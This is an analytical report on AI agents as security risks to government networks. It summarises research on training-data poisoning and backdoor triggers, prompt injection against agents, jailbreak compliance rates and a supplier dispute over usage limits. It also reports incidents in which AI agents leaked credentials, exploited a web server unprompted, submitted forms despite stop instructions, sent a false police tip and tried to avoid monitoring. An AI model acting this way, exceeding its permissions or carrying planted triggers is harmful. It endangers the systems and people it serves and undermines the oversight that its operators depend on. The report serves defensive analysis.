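The allied agencies warn that an adversary could use a compromised agent as it would a trusted insider, while the agent appeared to work normally. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists "synthetic insider threats" among the risks that agents bring. Intelligence agencies have long limited what trusted insiders can do, and much of that practice applies to agents with some adjustment.

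Agents can be tested much as staff are vetted, and Army Cyber Command already requires each agent to pass a job qualification. But a test result goes out of date faster than a background check, because a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight and a tool's owner can rewrite its description, while a person's character seldom changes so quickly. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. However, testers can give an agent the same opportunity to break the rules ten thousand times, and again after every update, which security officers cannot do with an employee.

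Separation of duties means that no one can complete a dangerous action alone. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing agents into those that read, those that coordinate and those that act. It also suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. These checks lose much of their value if the agents are copies of one model. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of fraudulent requests would together miss 1%, but two copies of a model that read the same misleading text might together miss nearly 10%.

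The agencies accept that agents can outpace human monitoring. An employee who wants to steal ten thousand files usually needs days, which leaves some time for a supervisor to notice or an alarm to go off, but an agent can go through them in minutes. Agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because an organisation can record everything an agent reads and writes, which it could hardly do with its staff.

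Fear of prison deters some people from selling secrets, but it does not deter an AI agent, and the adversary who misleads the agent may be safely abroad. Agents also have no debts, grudges or relatives that a foreign service could exploit. This removes some common reasons for betrayal, but also the warning signs that insider-threat programmes look for. A person who turns against an employer often changes over months, whereas a line of text can turn an agent between one step and the next, and the agent may behave normally again in its next task.

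### Whether this is only poor access management

A sceptic could say that the agencies' procurement scenario describes ordinary negligence, which has ordinary remedies. The organisation granted too much access, never reviewed it and let one system trust another without checking. An auditor might have found the same faults in a badly run payroll system twenty years ago.

Good evidence supports this view. In *NetInjectBench*, the test of agents that run networks, the most effective protection was conventional software that checked whether anyone had approved a change. The stolen keys and stale permissions in the agencies' scenarios would also endanger a system without AI.

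But conventional access management works best when someone can list in advance what a program needs to do. A payroll system makes much the same requests every month, whereas an agent decides what to request as it goes along. Organisations buy agents partly because nobody has to spell out each step, but an administrator who can't predict the steps will tend to grant access to everything the agent might need.

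The procurement agent has permission to approve payments, and access checks also don't examine its reason for approving one. In older software, the reason for an action is usually fixed in the code, where a programmer can inspect it, but an agent's reason can come from any text in its context window, including the output of a currency converter.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and classed about half of the attacks it found as specific to agents. That share reflects what researchers chose to study, which may be a poor guide to what adversaries do. The damage an attack causes depends largely on the agent's permissions, which an organisation can tighten. Good access management does less to prevent the attack itself, because an agent with exactly the right permissions can still be made to misuse them.

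### What tight permissions save and what they cost

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its current task needs. For the procurement agent, this might mean permission to read one contract and prepare one payment below a set limit. An adversary who compromised the currency converter might still cause a bad payment, but could no longer rewrite every contract in the store.

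Tests of a framework called AG2 give a rough idea of how much such limits can achieve. Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks on agents in AG2 succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with about 25% in most other frameworks with the same models, and nothing reached the listening server. The models still tried to carry out the planted instructions, but AG2's way of running tools seldom completed a call that would send data out. However, the researchers did not measure how well the agents performed their legitimate tasks, and the same limitation may also prevent agents from sending data when they are supposed to.

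Braga and colleagues point out that an agent is useful because of what it can access, but that giving it more access also increases its attack surface. Their design gives agents less freedom to act as the data becomes more sensitive. Agents in administrative work could gather non-sensitive data freely and write reports. Agents in tactical use could receive live sensor data from a ship or aircraft, but they could only raise alerts and make suggestions, and a human would control anything that affects weapons. Nobody has yet built the system, so it is unknown how much these restrictions would reduce speed and usefulness.

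Some military work suits an agent that can read widely but take few actions. The office agent described earlier had six sources and five possible actions, which gave it thirty direct paths from a source to an action. If it could only reply to its user, it would have six. An Army agent that hunts for intruders could likewise search widely and leave every change to the network to someone else. Planted text could still mislead it, and its answers could still reveal sensitive data to colleagues.

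Human approval is the other common limit, and the work it requires is easy to misjudge. Staff ran agents on GenAI.mil 1.1 million times in the first five weeks of Agent Designer. If one run in ten had needed a minute of someone's attention, reviewing them would have taken about 1,830 hours, or full-time work for nine people. A department with more than three million staff can spare nine people. But each of them would have had to judge around 490 requests a day, nearly all harmless, and they probably would not have read the last hundred as carefully as the first.

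## Compromised models, components and suppliers

Tight permissions and human reviewers limit the harm an agent can do when an outsider misleads it. They help less if the model was faulty before it reached the network, or if its maker becomes unable or unwilling to supply it. These dangers are usually called supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the definition in one US statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252: the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, at any point from design to maintenance, in order to spy on or disrupt it.

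With AI this can happen in three ways. An adversary may alter a model during training so that the finished product misbehaves. An adversary may tamper with a properly made file or piece of software on its way to the customer. Or the supplier may be the problem, because someone has hacked it, a government has coerced it, or it refuses to do what the customer wants. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting in court since March 2026 over whether a refusal belongs on this list.

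### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to change what a model learns. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker intended. The trigger can be a harmless-looking word because the attacker's instruction is already in the model's weights, whereas a prompt injection has to contain an instruction that a filter or a reader might notice.

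Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to type the trigger by chance. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities (10,000³), and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than thirty years.

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison. If the share were 0.1%, poisoning a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) would take around 155,000 documents of typical length.

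Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

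The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had been trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text in their training.

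The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model a backdoor that made it answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

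The web-text result does not show that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial model. The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because gibberish is easy to measure. A backdoor that made an agent leak files in particular circumstances would be more complicated and might need more examples. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with leading models. Training on web text is only the first stage of making a model, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that follows. Earlier research on that question is inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

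Adding clean data to a training set can also make a hidden behaviour appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

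They suggest that the task always appeared with the name in the first training set, so nothing linked the German to the name in particular. The clean lists included the same task without the name, so "Michael" became the difference between the two groups.

In a more worrying version, the poisoned examples showed an AI cheating on the tests that grade its work, always under a special prompt. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% under that prompt, but left it unchanged under a normal one. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and the experiments used only small models. Screening each batch of training data separately may therefore not be enough.

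This matters for the Pentagon's plan to let companies train models on classified data, which would probably come from many offices and contractors. A foreign government that expected its intercepted documents to end up in the training data could try to poison them. However, it could not examine the finished model to check whether the poisoning had worked, and it would still need a way to get the trigger into the model's input. An insider who helps prepare the data would find the attack much easier.

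### Files altered on the way

An AI system consists of a model file, the software that runs it, and the tools and connectors around it. These parts may come from different places, and an adversary who can't influence the model's training may be able to replace one of them before it reaches the customer.

The standard check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The developer publishes the hash, and the customer computes it again after delivery. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes will not match. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks its model files this way and accepts only secure file formats. The format matters because some older formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, while safer ones hold only the model's weights.

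A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, unless the attacker can also replace the published hash. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model before release. DoorDash treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which also gives some protection against a backdoor.

Hashes work particularly well for models on classified networks because the model file does not change from week to week. To update Claude, for example, the developer has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. An official who approves a file can therefore use its hash to confirm months later that the same file is still running.

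### Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but customers usually have to rely on the developer's account of how it was trained. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The armed forces may use such models too. Cyber Command's chief AI officer has said it will consider the strongest models whatever their country of origin.

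In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

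The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results are good evidence that these DeepSeek models had weak defences, which an attacker from any country could exploit. A developer that spends little on safety training would get similar results, so the findings are not evidence that DeepSeek weakened the models on purpose.

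A developer's nationality is also an unreliable guide to this kind of weakness. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 resisted poisoned tools far better than the American Llama 4 Maverick. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which China's Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A buyer can measure this resistance for any model without knowing its maker's motives.

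Much less evidence supports the suspicion of deliberate sabotage. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. Moolenaar said at the time that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. The chairmen published their report on 20 November, after studying Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Its twelve recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

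Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks. The report warns that the risks are growing and that ordinary security tests may miss them, but this is true of any AI system. Neither Uren nor Yeni Şafak mentions a backdoor that the investigators found in a Chinese model.

That absence is only weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. A developer could also plant one far more easily than an outsider, since it chooses all the training data. The chairmen's better argument, made in their July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, is about growing dependence on models from companies subject to Chinese control. Even an honest developer could later come under pressure from its government. That would not change a model the customer had already downloaded, but it could affect the next version.

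The risk also depends on how the customer runs the model. A Chinese developer's online service receives its customers' data. If a company runs the same model on its own isolated machines, the developer receives no data, and the remaining danger is in what the model does.

The case for excluding Chinese models from a military network is fairly strong even without proof of sabotage. A backdoor could do severe damage, and the department gives up relatively little because it has agreements with eight American companies for its classified networks. A private company would give up more, because US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through online services. A ban could be hard to enforce, however. The American company Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An agency would have to check what each product is built on, as well as who sells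 it.

### A break-in at a supplier

In early October 2026, Cathedral, a cyber security start-up, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Its researchers had tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's chat system. They also exposed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners.

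The agents did not reach Anthropic's source code or its models' weights. Inc. Russia, a business magazine summarising reporting by The Washington Post, adds that they did not reach customers' messages or Claude's replies either, and that there is no sign that anyone else used the flaws. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

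The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of the programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it followed industry practice and kept its access to a minimum. Each company stands to gain from its own account, Cathedral because it sells cyber security services to the government. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

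An intruder would need access to the training data, the training process or the weights to plant a backdoor in a model the armed forces use, and Cathedral's agents reached none of them. The intrusion is therefore evidence of a weakness in the supplier's business systems, not of a compromised model. But a foreign intelligence service could use staff names, internal conversations and customer contacts to decide whom to deceive or recruit next. The route through third-party software also means a military customer depends on the security of companies it has never dealt with.

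### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute that began with a contract, although nobody had accused the company of being hacked. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of AI to kill without human control).

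In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws.

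On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department formalised it in early March under two laws, § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and its negotiator with Anthropic, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his view, Anthropic's terms were more restrictive than the law and would give the company an "operational veto". Michael later added that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time whenever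 it needed an exception. He also cited the company's public criticism and an executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

Anthropic replied that it could do none of this to a model already on the department's networks. It hands over a finished model, which it can't see into, change or shut down afterwards. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before using it. The ban on the two uses is only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

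### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, and that § 3252 is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also pointed out that the department's conduct did not fit its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

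On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

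Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk of this kind under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The courts were interpreting different statutes, so both rulings can stand. The § 3252 designation is void and the § 4713 designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with the § 4713 designation, and warns that the appeals court's interpretation could also apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

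On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

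### Is a usage limit like sabotage?

If software fails to carry out an order in the middle of an operation, the commander has lost the use of it, whether a saboteur or a company's policy caused the failure. Security specialists try to keep systems available as well as secret, so the department has a reasonable basis for calling this a security matter. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over its lawful uses.

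Refusals sometimes get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But the episode shows that a contract does not list everything a model will refuse, because some refusals come from training.

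A refusal learned in training also resembles a backdoor, since both are behaviours stored in the weights that appear only with certain inputs, and a tester may miss either one. At the appeals hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is the department's best technical point, but it applies equally to the eight companies whose models the department chose for its classified networks, which would all be supply-chain risks if unpredictability were enough.

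Anthropic's limits differ from sabotage most clearly in being public. The company told the department which two uses it objected to and offered to help it move to another supplier. The department could plan around the limits, whereas sabotage depends on the victim not knowing about it. The limits also give outsiders no way into a network. An adversary can't use a clause in Anthropic's contract to steal a file or falsify a report, as it could use a poisoned model or a malicious tool.

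If Anthropic secretly changed Claude so that it passed the department's tests and then quietly failed at tasks the company disliked, that would be sabotage. The majority's point that motives don't matter is persuasive in such a case. But Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do this. The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the designation, which would be a strange way to treat a suspected saboteur, though understandable if it had no replacement ready.

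The record supports a narrower worry about dependence on a single supplier. While Claude was apparently the only large language model on the department's classified networks, the department would have been in difficulty if it had lost access for any reason, including a bankruptcy or a contract dispute. Having a second supplier ready would reduce that danger, but it would do much less about a backdoor, which could be active in the first supplier's model before anyone saw a reason to switch.

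## What the record of incidents shows

Most of the evidence that an adversary could exploit a military AI tool comes from tests, contests and flaws that researchers reported before any known attack used them. The public record of real incidents is much thinner. Calling AI a "major" attack vector could mean that attackers use it often, that it accounts for a large share of breaches, that it has caused very serious harm, or that it could cause such harm. So far the record supports only the last of these claims. A disputed incident on NIPRNet comes closest to supporting a stronger one.

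### A personal agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Department of Defense system. Constantin (2026) summarises the sources' account in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*. The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), and several intelligence agencies use it. The contractor wanted the agent to write code and set up cloud servers, and gave it the login details it would need.

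Those details gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. Its tasks also required internet access, and while online the agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, some passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) places the incident earlier in 2026 and reports that the agent ran for two months before anyone identified it.

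WIRED did not name the website, but NIST had already flagged it as high risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, a flaw in the site could let attackers feed instructions to an AI coding agent and steal credentials. That would be an indirect prompt injection, with the agent as a "confused deputy" through which attackers could misuse an administrator's powers. No public evidence shows that anyone used the flaw in this case. It is also unclear why the agent would have sent passwords to a website. Programmers sometimes paste a settings file into an online coding service without noticing the passwords in it, and the agent may have done something similar.

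The story is detailed and plausible but unproven. Accenture told WIRED that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not name the investigators or make clear whether it was denying that the contractor had connected the agent. The department said that it does not comment on the status of its networks, which is not evidence either way. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of login details confirmed, but the other accounts of the same WIRED article say only that it appears to have happened.

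If the contractor did connect the agent, sensitive data probably left the government's control, whether or not the agent sent anything to the flagged website. Claude Code normally sends the text it is working on to a model on Anthropic's servers, so any CUI the agent read would have gone there through a private account.

Matt Triner, who founded the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that a map of the network could help an attacker pick out important assets and see how systems connect. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker now with the consultancy IANS, warned the magazine that details which look unclassified can reveal something classified when combined.

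Williams was also worried about the code the agent had written. Teams often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to SIPRNet or JWICS, and Williams said that code could "operate completely normally" on NIPRNet and do something malicious on a secret network. For that to happen, someone would have had to manipulate the agent into writing harmful code, and reviewers would have had to miss it before the transfer. Reviewers are more likely to find a fault in code than a backdoor in a model because they can read code, but an agent can write a great deal of it in two months. Once on SIPRNet, the code could not easily send secrets out, though it could alter or delete them. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

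WIRED's sources also said Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government. A clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. It is not publicly known whether the clause applied here or whether Accenture broke it.

On the known facts, this was an accident that may have opened a route for an attacker. The contractor gave the agent its access, and no adversary is known to have been involved. Because the department had not chosen to run the tool, the case is weak evidence about GenAI.mil or the Army's own agents. It is better evidence that people will bring agents onto a sensitive network without permission, and that this can go unnoticed for months.

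### Agents on government websites

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

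OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the portal was an old, standalone system for aggregate statistics, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also described the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites, including the institute's, as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt described in the later documents.

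The agent got into Services Australia through a fault in an old web server, which a human hacker could also have used. Services Australia was not running the agent, so its own use of AI did not create the opening. No adversary was involved either, since OpenAI had not asked the agent to break into anything. The case is evidence that an AI agent can find and use such a fault without being told to, while doing an ordinary research task. Old faults that nobody had bothered to exploit are therefore more dangerous than they used to be, on military networks as well as civilian ones.

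The visa incident was milder. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process them because all were incomplete. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August, during internal tests.

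Anthropic does not name the organisations affected, but one case it describes may be the same one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased research model filed a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

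Nobody attacked anything in the visa incident, and no government data is known to have leaked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes all the cases, some of which involved working around access restrictions, as having "minimal real-world impact". The White House's new AI oversight unit described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The word "fraudulent" suggests an intent that nobody has shown. Otherwise the two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House was describing the lack of permission. Counting everything an agent did without permission will make the record look far more alarming than counting only the damage.

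OpenAI's agents have had similar encounters with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's and the Census Bureau's. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents, presumably OpenAI's.

### Ordinary breaches of the same period

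Government bodies continued to lose data through familiar security failures. On 5 October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information about thousands of its employees, according to IBTimes UK's summary of a Reuters report. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have exploited the unpatched flaw. Also in 2026, someone left keys to cloud systems used by CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, in a public code repository.

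Neither breach needed an AI tool on the victim's network. The FBI case is also more serious than any publicly recorded AI incident in government, because it exposed real people's information and a criminal group says it got in.

Reuters' sources said Accenture managed the platform in the FBI case, though the FBI has not publicly named the company. No one has established a link between that contractor and the one in the NIPRNet case. If both reports are right, the two incidents have less to do with AI than with how closely the government supervises the companies that run its systems.

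ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* describes an older, larger theft, in which Chinese hackers got into the cloud mailboxes of senior US officials in 2023 and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Those emails are far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the file names and aggregate statistics that the OpenAI agent saw in Australia.

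When the Medicare breach became public, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) listed seven large data breaches at Australian companies since 2022. The smallest affected about 900,000 current and former customers of an energy company, and the largest affected 12.9 million people whose prescriptions went through MediSecure. The article attributes none of the seven to AI. It attributes one to a stolen login and another to a breach of a third-party platform. The Medicare incident was small by comparison, but the newspaper chose these cases for their size, so they cannot show what share of all breaches involves AI.

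Two things limit what these comparisons show. First, unpatched servers and stolen passwords have been around for decades and almost every office is exposed to them, while GenAI.mil is only a year old. A new route can account for few breaches at first because few attackers have tried it. Second, attackers may have used AI in some of the ordinary breaches. A hacker might have used a model to find the FBI's missing patch, and the FBI might not be able to tell.

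### How many incidents there are

News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which a frontier model did something evaluators would consider problematic. The cases include escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. Axios's sources expected the total to rise.

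That number is a poor measure of AI as a route of attack. It includes failed attempts, and some of the cases come from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The total also needs to be compared with the number of runs reviewed. The OpenAI review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of test and training runs. If the companies had found 30,000 incidents in 3 billion runs, the rate would be one in 100,000.

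Narrower searches produce much smaller numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet. The article attributes the problem to poor control over the places where companies run models without safeguards, not to models escaping in general. Because the four are models rather than incidents, dividing by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

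METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Because these counts depend on what companies publish, they do not show whose models cause the most incidents. METR obtained two more cases from companies that shared them anonymously.

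These lists also consist mostly of cases in which an agent misbehaved without any attacker. Such misbehaviour is a real security problem, and an adversary might be able to exploit the same tendencies. But people who cite the larger totals as proof that AI is a major attack vector are wrongly counting these cases as break-ins.

There appears to be no official figure for the share of US government breaches that involve AI. Producing one would be hard because most incidents have several causes. An official could reasonably record the NIPRNet case as a leaked password, a misused account, a contractor breaking the rules or an AI incident. If an email with hidden instructions made an AI office assistant send out a file, the agency might well record it as phishing. Two agencies with identical incidents could therefore report very different shares for AI.

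### Harm that could happen

The OECD runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, in which AI has contributed to actual harm, from AI hazards, in which it plausibly could. Most of the argument for AI as a major route of attack concerns hazards. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes a case in which the AI itself was the target, and unauthorised users reached Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cyber security model, through a third-party contractor that had legitimate access.

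An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure government computer systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model found them during a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. If that is right, even highly secure networks have faults that an AI model can find. An adversary with a similar model might find them too, but would first have to get into any network that is isolated.

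The faults found in the test were in the government's systems and would be there whether or not the agencies used AI. Like the 2025 espionage campaign, the test is better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of any weakness in the defenders' AI tools.

Potential harm is also a weak reason to call AI a major route of attack, because many other things could cause a disaster on a military network. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. Harry Coker, a former senior intelligence official, said a spy would see this as an avenue for "extremely valuable access". This arrangement would also count as a major route of attack if potential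 harm were the test.

The risk of attack through AI tools deserves more weight than most hypothetical dangers, because researchers have repeatedly made real products leak data, as with EchoLeak, and contestants have broken every model they were given to attack. The public record contains almost no information about how often a capable adversary will try such an attack on a government network, or how often it will succeed against all the other defences there.

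### What the public record leaves out

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises the part that AI played, reports it and agrees to publish it. Many incidents are probably never noticed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team did not document the breach until 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first looked at the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts".

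A smaller incident took even longer to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later.

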